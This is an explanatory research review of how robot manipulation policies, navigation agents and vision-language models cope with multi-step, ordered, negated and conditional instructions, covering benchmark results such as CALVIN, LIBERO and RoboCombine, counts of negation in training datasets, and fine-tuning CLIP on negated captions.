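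A score clearly below the product means that something goes wrong when the steps are joined. The cause isn't necessarily language, because the first step may leave the arm in an awkward position for the second. To test whether the robot follows the order in the command, researchers can give "touch the cup, then the bowl" and "touch the bowl, then the cup" in the same scene and count how often the order is right when the robot touches both. A policy that always starts with the cup gets 100% on one command and 0% on the other, or 50% overall. Commands like "touch the cup after the bowl" make the test stricter, because a policy that acts on objects in the order they are mentioned will fail.

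### CALVIN gives one instruction at a time

CALVIN, a standard test of chained manipulation, has 1,000 chains of five tasks (*Variational Cognitive Memory Abstraction for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). The robot carries out each chain in a single run, with no scene reset between tasks. But Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, point out that the official evaluator issues one instruction at a time and moves on when the simulator confirms success. The policy therefore never receives the whole sequence, and it doesn't have to detect when a step has ended or keep track of which steps remain.

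For each policy, the table shows the share of chains in which it completed all five tasks and the share that its success on the first task would predict. The figures come from Liu and colleagues, *RoboSeed* (2026), *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) and *FluentAct* (2026). The papers used different set-ups, so the table is not a ranking.

| Policy | First task | All five, predicted | All five, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
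| *RoboSeed* | 88.9% | 55.5% | 57.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, plain instructions | 91.8% | 65.2% | 48.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, logical formulas | 89.9% | 58.7% | 62.3% |
| *EmbodiedSkills* | 99.5% | 97.5% | 77.9% |
| *FluentAct* | 98.9% | 94.6% | 80.7% |

Two of the policies roughly match or slightly exceed the prediction, but the two strongest fall well short of it. In *EmbodiedSkills*, the policy completed the second task in 97% of the chains that reached it, but the fifth in only 90%. The policy receives each instruction separately, so misreading the order of the tasks can't explain the drop. The first task starts from a tidy scene, whereas later ones start with the arm and objects wherever the previous task left them. Later tasks may also be inherently harder, which would make the prediction too high.

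### The long LIBERO tasks don't test order either

LIBERO-Long, the part of LIBERO with the longest tasks, gives the policy the whole instruction at the start. Scores are now high. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) lists 53.7% for OpenVLA, 85.2% for π0, 92.4% for π0.5 and 96.0% for the best model in its comparison.

*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) lists ten instructions, none of which requires a policy to get the order of the steps from the wording. Six ask the robot to put two objects somewhere, such as two moka pots on the stove, and either can go first. A seventh asks it to turn on the stove and put a pot on it, which also works in either order. In the other three, only one order is physically possible. The robot can't place a book before picking it up, and it can't put a bowl in a drawer or a mug in a microwave that it has already closed.

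Runs are scored only on their result. In the examples in *PermVLA* (2026), a run succeeds if the goal condition holds when time runs out, so a policy that put the bowl in the drawer but left the drawer open failed. This is a reasonable test of whether a policy can finish a two-part job. But the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions scored only 6 points lower on these tasks than the one trained with instructions, so most of the score evidently comes from repeating a learned routine.

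### New combinations of familiar skills

Zhang, Yang and colleagues built RoboCombine, a simulated benchmark that makes the product test possible (*Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, 2026). It has 19 commands of the form "s₁, then s₂", such as placing a cup on a coaster and then bread in a basket. The policies tested on it had learned each skill separately, but not the combinations.

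For 18 of the pairs, other researchers have published success rates for the separate skills. Multiplying the two rates in each pair gives an average of about 77% for a policy called Motus and 64% for π0.5. When given the full command, Motus completed both steps in order in 10.0% of runs and π0.5 in 0.3%. These results are far below the multiplied rates, even allowing for differences between the other researchers' tests and this one.

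To remove the language problem, the researchers then gave each policy one instruction at a time, in the right order, and switched to the second at the right moment. Motus's success rate rose to 19.7% and π0.5's to 1.6%, so most of the shortfall remained. Zhang and colleagues blame what they call the start state gap, in which a policy has practised each skill only from standard starting positions and not from where another skill ends. When they gave π0.5 extra training on single skills that started from states near the end of other successful demonstrations, its success rate rose from 2.6% to 18.2% (the 2.6% comes from a separate set of runs).

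Their figures suggest a second cause. Before the extra training, π0.5 completed the first step in about 133 of 380 runs, or 35%, although its success rates on those same steps average about 80% when they are run separately. The robot had not yet switched tasks, so awkward starting positions can't explain this part of the drop. The objects for the second task were also on the table and may have got in the way or distracted the policy.

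RoboCombine records the order of the steps, which LIBERO-Long does not. But no pair of skills appears in both orders, so a policy could still pass without distinguishing "A then B" from "B then A". The RoboInF commands to press switches in different orders, mentioned in the previous section, come closer to testing this distinction.

### SCAN and what newer models achieve

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's SCAN benchmark (2018) directly tests whether a model puts actions in the right order, but it has no images or robot. The model translates commands into sequences of actions, so "jump twice and walk right" becomes JUMP JUMP RTURN WALK. As *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) explains, "and" keeps the order of the two parts and "after" reverses it. The correct output for "walk after jump" is therefore JUMP WALK.

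The recurrent networks that Lake and Baroni tested succeeded only when the test commands closely resembled the training ones, according to *CompoST* (2025). Newer systems do much better. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% accuracy for a model trained on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN's own examples. Ordinary transformers trained directly on SCAN still failed on longer commands and new sentence patterns. Reinforcement learning helps with length, but accuracy in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) still fell as the required output got longer. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) says that many near-perfect methods need extra generated data or special architectures that nobody has shown to work at scale beyond such benchmarks.

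A later benchmark, gSCAN, placed similar commands in a small grid world, where the meaning of "the small circle" depends on which other circles are present. It tests grounding, but not the handovers between movements that cause a lot of trouble in RoboCombine.

### Stating the order explicitly

Policies that struggle to get the order of steps from a sentence might do better with another notation. Liu and colleagues replaced the instruction with a formula in temporal logic, which states what must become true and in what order. They tested this on two simulated tasks that required rearranging bowls by way of an empty plate. A policy given formulas succeeded in 60% of trials on the first task and 55% on the second, compared with 5% and 0% for a policy given ordinary instructions.

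These gains don't show that the first policy misread its instructions, because the wording may have left it to work out the order of the moves. The second policy also had extra training designed for the formulas. Without that training, policies completed an average of 2.7 tasks per chain on CALVIN when given formulas, compared with 3.5 when given plain language.

In another test, a simulated arm had to reach several goals in a set order. Plain language scored 59%, formulas 77%, and formulas with the extra training 87%. All three policies scored 100% with a single goal, which makes the first figure look like a clear failure of composition. But a policy passed if any of 256 attempts worked. Suppose each attempt reaches a given goal 10% of the time. With 256 attempts, success on one goal is practically certain, while three goals in a row succeed only about 23% of the time:

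1 − (1 − 0.1³)²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.23

A policy with no difficulty in combining goals could therefore show the same pattern.

### Following a route

Route descriptions are long sequences in which each step depends on the previous one. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 14 general-purpose models follow written routes through simulated buildings. Each model had a view from a single camera and four actions (forward, left, right and stop). On the R2R-CE routes, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 82.3% over three runs, compared with 94% for a human tester. On a second set of routes, RxR-CE, GPT-6 Astra reached 89%, above the tester's 83%.

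The researchers examined one run in which Opus 5.5 followed 82 of 100 routes.

| Main cause of failure | Routes |
|---|---|
| Chose the wrong object or opening | 7 |
| Took roughly the right route but stopped in the wrong place | 5 |
| Kept widening its search when a landmark didn't appear | 4 |
| Got stuck on an obstacle | 2 |

In 11 of the 18 failures (the first and third rows), the agent committed to the first or most salient match and never changed its choice. One instruction mentioned "the glass info panes". The agent settled on the first glass display case it saw, walked along it, faced the doorway it should have taken, then turned back to the case and stopped after only 56 of its 500 permitted moves.

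The right option was in view at some point in 14 of the failures, but the agent turned back in only three, too late to help. It often had reason to reconsider, since 15 of its 18 closing messages said that it could not confirm its arrival. (Opus 5.5 also did the analysis, by reading the logs and images, and no person checked it independently.)

These are mostly failures of grounding and checking, and nothing in them suggests that the agent did the steps in the wrong order. If a typical route has five steps, 82% corresponds to about 96% per step, which is a good rate, but one wrong turn can make the rest of the description useless. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how a missed landmark can corrupt a navigation agent's memory, then its plan and finally its movements. They compared each component's output with a reference answer to find the error responsible.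 When they used these reference answers to repair failed runs, 81% to 97% of the repairs worked.

### Text models with several constraints

Text models fail more often as instructions accumulate, even when one mistake doesn't lead to the next. In *ComplexIF*, users add format constraints over a conversation, and the final answer has to satisfy all of them. On average, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Most models' pass rate with three constraints was about a third of their rate with one, while two Gemini models kept about half.

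The rate at which models satisfied each individual constraint stayed between 33% and 40%, so this drop does not show a severe weakness in combining constraints. If failures were independent, a model that satisfied each constraint 40% of the time would keep only 16% of its single-constraint rate, and one that satisfied each constraint 95% of the time would keep 90%. As the previous section noted, the models kept more than 16%.

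The models didn't forget early constraints either, at least in conversations of up to ten turns. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.5-27B's overall pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6%. The constraints have no order, though, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would follow "first A, then B".

### Planners and end-to-end policies

An end-to-end policy without a planner receives the whole command at once, rather than one subtask at a time, and has to keep track of the steps itself. Training such a policy on complete sequences works mainly for those sequences. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues' policy succeeded on 40.0% of the combinations it was trained on, 15.0% of combinations that partly overlapped with the training ones, and 4.4% of entirely different ones.

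They also tested 13 sequences of two to five steps on a real two-armed robot. The table shows average progress through each sequence, where 1 means the robot finished every step.

| Sequences | Full command | Full command, trained on sequences | Separate subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the sequence training | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Partly overlapping | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Entirely different | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

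Splitting the command gave a very large advantage on new sequences but none on the trained ones. In *RoboHiMan*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit on a real robot, where π0.5's success on composed tasks rose from 17.5% to 47.5%, and from 10.0% to 27.5% when they added distractors, moved objects or interfered by hand.

In both studies, the planner could not get the order wrong. Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct list of subtasks, and the *RoboHiMan* planner issued instructions written by people, moving to the next one whenever the arm had been idle near its starting position for a set time. These gains are best read as what a perfect planner would achieve.

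A learned planner did far worse. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter VLM, to name the current subtask from the camera image. On composed tasks in simulation, it named the right subtask for at most 30.5% of the images. With this planner, success fell from 39.5% to 1.3%, so a bad planner can lower success by more than a good one raises it. Qwen2.5-VL is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger model would presumably make fewer mistakes.

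Systems can also misjudge when a step has ended. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to estimate progress from the camera image and the current instruction, and the system moved to the next subtask when the estimate passed a threshold. Average progress on the real robot was 0.67 with these estimates and 0.75 when the system switched at the right moments.

The policy also has to respond when its instruction changes. *Heed* (2026) switched a GR00T policy's instruction partway through a simulated task. The policy completed the new task in only 4.4% of runs and mostly continued the old one, although it solved about 81% of the same kind of tasks when given the instruction from the start. A planner that waits until a step is complete before changing the instruction would avoid some of these failures, but one that needs to correct the robot mid-movement would not.

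A powerful model could do both the planning and the steering, as Opus 5.5 did on the routes. For manipulation, this still takes a lot of reasoning. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) trained a reasoning VLM to control the arm directly. It scored 53.2% on LIBERO-Long, against 92.4% for π0.5, and a third of its runs ended because it used up its 256,000-token context. With little reasoning, it scored 2.5%.

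In navigation, the strongest models already do better without a fixed procedure. Zhou and colleagues put several models into two existing systems that fix in advance when the model looks, plans and checks. GPT-5.5's score rose from 46% to 49% and 54% in the two systems, while Opus 5.5's fell from 82% to 65% and 69%. The systems' method of moving between suggested waypoints did not cause the drop, because Opus 5.5 scored 84% when it used waypoints without the fixed procedure.

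## Counting these constructions in training data

Scarce training examples are a common explanation for why CLIP misreads "no toaster" and why robots hand over a knife that the instruction excluded. Testing this explanation starts with counting how often negations, conditions and sequences occur in the data. Published counts for negations and conditions are low, but they depend heavily on which words the search looks for and whether anyone reads the matches.

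### Negation in image captions

*Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) counted negation words in LAION-400M, a collection of 414 million captioned web images often used to train public versions of CLIP. About 2.9 million captions (0.704%) contain one, and negation words make up 0.083% of all words. Negation is much more common in ordinary prose. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) cites an estimate that about 9% of Wikipedia sentences contain a negation.

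In many of the LAION captions, the negation has nothing to do with the picture, so a model can't learn anything about absence from them. A caption for a rib recipe includes "You will NOT fail with this technique", and another, about how to change a car battery, includes "WITHOUT losing settings".

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched four bodies of text for "not" and "n't" to estimate how often these words express a negation visible in the image. They read 100 of the hits from each body and counted those that did. They did the same for "before" and "after", which describe order in time. The table gives each estimate as a share of all the texts.

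| Text | "not" or "n't" | Visible negation | "before" or "after" | Visible order in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B captions | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| COCO captions | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Training text of LLaVA-1.5 | 5.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Training text of Molmo | 6.0% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

In LAION-2B, only about one in eight keyword hits for negation was genuine. The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of its captions, far more often than any usable "not". The training text of the generative VLMs LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo contained more negation, but still much less than a keyword search suggests.

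These shares are small, but 0.1% of two billion captions is two million. A random batch of the size CLIP uses, however, would contain only about 33 such captions, and rarely an affirmative counterpart to any of them.

### Why people leave out what is absent

van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016), in *Pragmatic factors in image description*, looked at how people use negation in Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with five captions each. They searched for a longer list of words, including "no", "without", "nobody" and verbs such as "lack" and "miss". This found 896 captions, or 0.56%, of which 31 were false alarms. The same search found 0.54% in COCO.

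That is almost three times the 0.2% that Kamath and colleagues found in COCO, and the difference seems to come from the word lists. In Flickr30K, "not" and "n't" make up only 30% of the matches. If COCO is similar, searching for only those two words should match about 0.16% of its captions, which rounds to 0.2%.

People mainly use negation when something differs from what they expected. In an example from van Miltenburg and colleagues, someone might remark that Queen Elizabeth isn't wearing a dress if she appeared in jeans, but nobody would remark on the missing jeans if she wore a dress. Any photograph lacks an endless number of things, so people captioning a picture of a dog and a cat have no reason to write that there are no parrots. Kamath and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

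Whether to mention an absence is also a matter of taste. Among the Flickr30K images with at least one negated caption, 86% have only one out of five. (The paper gives 72% for COCO, but its own table works out at 86% there too.)

The negations people do write cover a narrow range. In Flickr30K, 488 negations say that something is absent, 90 deny an action and only 25 deny a property, as in "the apple that is not rotten". Almost a third of the negated captions say that someone is shirtless, and another 7% are about missing shoes. A model can learn to match the fixed phrase "without a shirt" to bare chests and still not learn what "without" means before other nouns.

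In a controlled experiment, Kamath and colleagues showed that people can easily describe absences when asked. Annotators captioned the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. A visible negation appeared in 2 captions with COCO's own instructions, 3 with those for LLaVA-1.5, 12 with those for PixMo, which is part of Molmo's training data, and 52 with instructions that specifically requested negation. When the instructions asked for longer captions instead, none of the 50 captions, each at least 50 words long, contained a negation.

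People also have reason to use negation when they need to tell similar things apart. Park and colleagues based a negation test on RefCOCOg, a dataset of phrases that each pick out one object in a photograph, because such phrases contain negation more often than captions do. Even so, *ViGiL3D* (2025) reports that negation is rare in datasets of descriptions for finding objects in 3D scenes, and that the datasets that include it are specialised or limited in other ways.

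### Repetition in robot datasets

Robot commands in training data are often closer to captions than to requests. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) explains that, for BridgeData V2, the people operating the robot wrote a description of the intended task for each demonstration. People rarely need "not" or "if" to describe a single successful movement.

The most detailed count is an audit by Wanna and colleagues, published at the ACL conference in July 2026. It covers four datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection that many VLAs train on: RT-1 (kitchen tasks), BRIDGE (varied household tasks), TacoPlay (unstructured play with toys and blocks) and Language Table (pushing shapes around a table). It also covers LIBERO and, for comparison, two datasets with richer language, ALFRED (step-by-step household instructions) and SCOUT (free conversation between people and a robot that explores a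 building).

| Dataset | All sentences | Distinct sentences | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 49 |
| BRIDGE | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1,189 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 74 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 928 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 79 |
| ALFRED | 162,000 | 126,005 | 2,627 |
| SCOUT | 23,000 | 8,795 | 1,631 |

Distinct sentences make up less than 2% of the total in the first five datasets, compared with 99.8% in Alpaca, a set of written instructions for training language models. Sentence patterns also repeat. In TacoPlay, a quarter of the distinct commands have the same grammatical form as "put the purple block on the table".

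The 2% figure probably makes some of these datasets look more repetitive than they are, because the totals seem to count a command once for every camera frame. *Lost in Reconstruction* describes a filtered version of BridgeData V2, the larger successor to BRIDGE, with 27,575 demonstrations of about 37 frames each. If BRIDGE's demonstrations are about as long, its 864,000 sentences come from about 23,000 demonstrations, with one distinct sentence for every two demonstrations. RT-1 would still be extremely repetitive, with about 170 demonstrations per distinct sentence.

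Narrow wording in training data may make policies fragile. In *Let's Talk About Language! Investigating Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, an earlier version of the audit, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the ten instructions of LIBERO's long tasks to depart from the usual verbs and sentence patterns. OpenVLA's average success rate fell from 66% to 32%. The test didn't vary the training data, so it can't show that repetitive wording there caused the drop.

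### Counts of negations, conditions, sequences and loops

Wanna and colleagues labelled the three smallest datasets by hand. For the others, they had a language model parse each sentence, which means marking every word's part of speech and the word it depends on. A program then applied rules to the parses and the words:

| Construction | What the rules look for |
|---|---|
| Negation | Words such as "not", "don't" and "never", or a negation link in the parse |
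| Condition | Words such as "if" and "unless", or a conditional clause in the parse |
| Several steps | "And", "then", punctuation or a chain of commands |
| Loop | "Again", "repeat" or other signs of repetition |

The next table gives the number of sentences with each construction. The percentages are each count divided by the number of distinct sentences, and they do not appear in the paper.

| Dataset | Negation | Condition | Several steps | Loop |
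|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 0 | 0 | 82 (14%) | 0 |
| BRIDGE | 27 (0.23%) | 2 (0.02%) | 3,113 (27%) | 139 (1.2%) |
| TacoPlay | 0 | 0 | 104 (26%) | 0 |
| Language Table | 26 (0.02%) | 6 (0.005%) | 22,164 (17%) | 4,579 (3.6%) |
| LIBERO | 0 | 0 | 959 (unclear) | 0 |
| ALFRED | 22 (0.02%) | 275 (0.22%) | 56,026 (44%) | 3,313 (2.6%) |
| SCOUT | 122 (1.4%) | 85 (1.0%) | 1,890 (21%) | 379 (4.3%) |

The counts of zero for negation and conditions in RT-1 are certain, because the paper prints the full 49-word vocabulary. It includes "and" but none of the words "not", "no", "if", "then", "except" or "without".

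The count of 959 multi-step sentences in LIBERO must include repeats, since the dataset has only 112 distinct sentences. That count is 15% of all 6,500 sentences, which doesn't fit the paper's remark that multi-step commands are particularly notable in LIBERO. The remark may come from the paper's earlier version, which covered only the ten long tasks.

The paper is also inconsistent about the overall rate. Its introduction says negation appears in under 1% of commands in every dataset, while its results section puts negations and conditionals at under 2%. When distinct sentences are counted, SCOUT exceeds the 1% limit, but every dataset is within the 2% limit. In the datasets that VLAs train on, all the rates for both constructions are below 0.25%, well under either limit.

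Even these numbers are too high, judging by the examples that Wanna and colleagues print. Both conditionals counted in BRIDGE are typing errors, with "if" in place of "of", as in "the middle if the table". The three BRIDGE negations in the paper are complaints from annotators who couldn't see the images, such as "video frames not showing". The SCOUT negations are remarks in a conversation, such as "i don't know what the red thing was". Only two of the nine printed negations tell a robot not to do something. Both are from ALFRED, and one is "Slice the tomato on the counter but do not put down the knife".

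### The detector on five sentences

The rules handle plain cases like "the apple that is not rotten". Applying them by hand to five less convenient commands shows where they go wrong. (The paper gives examples of the words, not complete lists, so this only approximates the real program.)

| Command | What the rules find | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| "Give me a tool, except the knife" | No negation, but perhaps several steps because of the comma | An exclusion |
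| "Move the cup and the bowl" | Several steps, because of "and" | One step or two, depending on the definition |
| "Take the pot off the stove when it boils" | A condition, if the parse marks the "when" clause | A condition to watch for |
| "See if there's a doorway" | A condition | A request to check something |
| "Wash the apple before you cut it" | No sequence, as it has no "and", "then" or comma | Two steps in a fixed order |

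The first command, from Li and colleagues, is the kind that matters for safety, but a search for the listed negation words misses it. The boiling-pot command is harder to classify. A search for only "if" and "unless" would miss it, but the parse apparently helps, since ALFRED's printed conditionals include "when" clauses. However, the parse also counts commands like "turn right when you get to it", in which "when" only gives the timing. In SCOUT, the program counted "See if there's a doorway" as a conditional, although "if" there means "whether".

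A longer word list would catch more exclusions. Kang and colleagues counted 57,874 negation cues in captions that GPT-4o had written for their training set, and 17% were something other than "not", "no", "without", "never" or "n't". If robot commands had the same mix, including the other cues would raise a count based on those five by a fifth. Longer lists also produce more false positives. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* uses 214 cues, including prefixes, and warns that many words that begin with "a-", such as "attention", aren't negations.

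### How well people agreed with the detector

To check the automatic labels, Wanna and colleagues drew 500 distinct sentences from each of the four larger datasets. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. If pₒ is the share of sentences on which two labellers agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each says yes, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

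A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When van Miltenburg and colleagues sorted the Flickr30K negations into types, two of them reached a kappa of 0.67. In the table below, the first column of figures compares two people who judged whether the program's labels were correct. The other columns compare the program with one person.

| Dataset | Two people | Negation | Condition | Several steps | Loop |
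|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| SCOUT | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| BRIDGE | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Language Table | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.90 |

On the three small datasets, which people labelled by hand, agreement was perfect.

The perfect scores for negation and conditions are weaker evidence than they look. At the detected rates, 500 sentences from Language Table would contain 0.1 negations on average, so the sample most likely had none to disagree about. A sample of 500 from BRIDGE had only about an 8% chance of including either of its two mistyped "conditionals". BRIDGE's 0.50 for negation could come from just two disagreements. Only SCOUT's sample is likely to have contained several examples of each construction, about seven negations and five conditionals.

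A sample this small also gives little information about misses. If the person who checked Language Table found no missed negations in 500 sentences, the true miss rate could still be 0.6%, because that rate would produce the same result 5% of the time (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Negation could therefore be up to 30 times as common as the counted 0.02%, though it would still be rare.

The low scores for multi-step commands have a different cause. Wanna and colleagues explain that it was unclear whether a command like "move X and Y" should count as one step, based on its grammar, or two, based on what the robot has to do.

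The figures also suggest which way the program erred. In Language Table, it labelled 17.4% of distinct sentences as multi-step and was wrong on 14% of the sample. If every error was a false alarm, the true share is 3.4%. Chance agreement is then 0.174 × 0.034 + 0.826 × 0.966 ≈ 0.804, and

κ = (0.86 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.29

which matches the reported value. If every error was a miss, kappa would be 0.63. SCOUT's 0.20 points the same way, and its printed examples include fragments like "and take a picture", which contain one step and an "and". Multi-step commands are clearly common in ALFRED and BRIDGE, but in Language Table and SCOUT they may make up only a few percent of distinct sentences, at least if "move X and Y" counts as one step.

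### Newer datasets

Researchers have also described the language of newer robot datasets, mostly by its variety. DROID, a large collection of demonstrations with one type of robot arm in many real settings, has 49,629 unique tasks according to *Green-VLA* (2026). *MolmoAct2* (2026) reports that 95% of its 75,000 successful demonstrations come with three instructions each, or about 214,000 instructions in total. These figures don't measure how many instructions contain "not" or "if". The MolmoAct2 team also wrote new annotations before training, so counting these words in the original instructions wouldn't show how often they appeared in that model's training data.

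*Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) compares datasets by their nouns, verbs and adjectives. One of its measures is the largest number h for which at least h different words occur at least h times each. *Lost in Reconstruction* uses a parser to find the main verb of each BridgeData V2 instruction. Such measures are useful for judging the range of objects and actions, but they leave out "not" and "if", which are not nouns, verbs or adjectives. Adding negations to a dataset, or removing them all, could therefore leave its scores almost unchanged.

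### What a better count would record

The simplest improvement is to check the program's matches by hand. It flagged 61 negations and conditionals in BRIDGE and Language Table combined, which a person could read in a few minutes. Finding the ones it missed takes more work, but searching for "except", "without", "other than" and "instead of" would be a good start.

For each genuine match, researchers should record what the negation applies to. "Don't place it into the box" forbids an action, while "the cup that is not full" excludes an object by a property. A policy trained on many examples of one type may learn nothing about the other. The Flickr30K categories show how unevenly types of negation can be distributed.

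A count should also give the number of distinct sentences and the number of demonstrations for each construction. A policy can memorise one negated command with 1,000 demonstrations much more easily than 1,000 different negated commands with one demonstration each. The audit counts distinct sentences, so it doesn't show how often negation appears in training.

The hardest thing to record is whether the construction makes any difference in the scene. If there is no knife on the table, "a tool, except the knife" means the same as "a tool". Let A(v, ℓ) be the set of outcomes that would satisfy command ℓ in scene v, and let ℓ′ be the command with the exclusion or condition removed. The construction matters in a demonstration if

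A(v, ℓ) ≠ A(v, ℓ′)

In a dataset of 10,000 demonstrations, 100 might have instructions that include "except the knife", a rate of 1%. If a knife is within reach in only 30 of those, the rate that matters is 0.3%.

Simulated datasets can record this automatically, much as the benchmark by Lee and colleagues records whether each condition is true. For real demonstrations, a person or a VLM would have to check the images.

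For sequences, the equivalent question is whether the steps could happen in another order. Many of the audit's printed examples, such as RT-1's "pick apple from top drawer and place on counter" and TacoPlay's "take the purple block and rotate it right", allow only one order, as do some of LIBERO's long tasks. BRIDGE has at least one exception, a command to put a pan on the stove and an egg in the pan, which a robot could do in either order.

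## Adding the missing constructions to training data

If models misread "not" and "if" because they rarely meet them in training, adding more examples should help. An earlier study of objects makes this plausible. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five training collections and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models (10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators). Performance rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count f:

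performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀ f

Each further gain of b points therefore takes ten times as many examples. The pattern held even after the researchers took a collection of 200 million images and removed the 50 million most similar to the test images.

Their concepts were mostly nouns and class names, with a few actions such as "brushing teeth". They counted an example only if the caption mentioned the concept and a tagging program also found it in the picture. That method can't count "no dog", because the picture shouldn't contain a dog.

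Visible negation occurs in an estimated two million captions in LAION-2B, and an object that appeared in that many captions would hardly count as rare. But CLIP's training batches mostly lack pairs of captions that differ only in the negation. Models may therefore need either more negated captions or more of these contrasting pairs. Experiments that train CLIP further on negated captions give some idea of which they need.

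### Making a negated caption

Most web captions don't mention what is absent, so researchers generate captions that do. Alhamoud and colleagues started from CC12M, a collection of about 10 million captioned web images. Given a caption about a dog on a beach, a language model lists the objects mentioned and proposes plausible ones that aren't, such as an umbrella. An object detector checks that the umbrella is absent from the image. The language model then writes a natural caption, such as "a dog runs along a beach with no umbrellas in sight".

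Park and colleagues used a similar process to train NegationCLIP, using a generative VLM to check that objects were absent. They also tested whether the absent object has to be plausible. When trained with plausible absent objects, the smallest CLIP scored 80.2% on VALSE's questions about whether an object is present, compared with 73.8% when trained with random ones. With a larger CLIP, the gap was about one point.

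They got more varied negations from a second source, questions about photographs to which the answer was "no". They had a language model work each answer into the caption, so the negation could apply to an action or a property as well as an object. On NegRefCOCOg, their test of 440 descriptions containing negations, models trained on these 82,000 captions did at least as well as models trained on 147,000 captions about absent objects. This held at all four model sizes, which suggests that variety mattered at least as much as quantity.

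*TNG-CLIP* (Cai, Thomason and Rostami, 2025) generates captions containing negation during training, which adds only 2.5% to the training time. For each image, it finds the most similar image in the batch and picks a noun that appears in that image's caption but not in the original's. It then fills in one of 46 templates to produce a caption such as "There is a dog playing a ball, but not a boy around". It doesn't check whether the object named as absent is actually in the picture, so some of these captions are presumably false.

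| Training data | Size | What the captions deny | Check for absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Neg, used for CoN-CLIP | 188,246 negated captions | Something in the picture | Not needed |
| NegationCLIP | 229,000 captions | Absent objects, actions and properties | VLM, or existing "no" answers |
| CC12M-NegCap | About 30 million captions | Absent objects | Object detector |
| CC12M-NegMCQ | About 40 million captions | Absent objects in right captions, present ones in some wrong captions | Object detector |
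| TNG-CLIP | New captions in every pass | Nouns from similar images, or another image's whole caption | None |

### Gains from fine-tuning

As a control, Alhamoud and colleagues trained a CLIP model further on the ordinary CC12M captions. The table shows their results on COCO. For NegFull, they combined the two negated sets and trained the model partly on multiple-choice questions.

| Model and further training | Ordinary recall@5 | Negated recall@5 | Multiple choice |
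|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, none | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| CLIP, ordinary captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| CLIP, NegCap | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| CLIP, NegFull | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |
| NegCLIP, none | 68.7% | 64.4% | 28.6% |
| NegCLIP, ordinary captions | 70.2% | 66.0% | 28.9% |
| NegCLIP, NegCap | 68.6% | 67.5% | 40.4% |
| NegCLIP, NegFull | 69.0% | 67.0% | 56.2% |

The paper reports the multiple-choice gain as 28% in its abstract and 40% in its introduction. The 28% matches NegCLIP's rise of 27.6 percentage points. No model gained 40 points, but the 40% may come from CLIP's rise of 15.2 points, which is a 39% increase over its starting score.

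The abstract also reports a 10% increase in recall on negated queries, which matches CLIP's rise from 48.0% to 57.8%. Training on ordinary captions alone produced two thirds of that gain, so the negated captions added only 3.3 points. CLIP did worse at negated search when trained on NegFull than when trained on ordinary captions.

The multiple-choice gains can't come from extra training alone, since training on ordinary captions lowered CLIP's score. But some of NegFull's advantage over NegCap may come from practice with the format, because its training questions, like the test questions, have one right caption and three hard negatives. NegFull's score is well below the 70% or more that most parser-based corrections reached on these questions without changing CLIP's weights.

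NegCap reduced the gap between ordinary and negated search from 6.8 points to 0.7. CLIP may have learned to exclude objects, or it may have learned to ignore the added denial, which would also close the gap. Deleting the denial from the query works about as well.

It is also hard to say how much of NegationCLIP's improvement on negation came from the negations in its training captions, because there was no control trained on the same captions without them. On NegRefCOCOg, the smallest version's score rose from 57.7% to 64.1%, where guessing gives 50%, and the other sizes gained about as much. But its ordinary recall on COCO also rose by 13 points, probably because much of its training used COCO captions.

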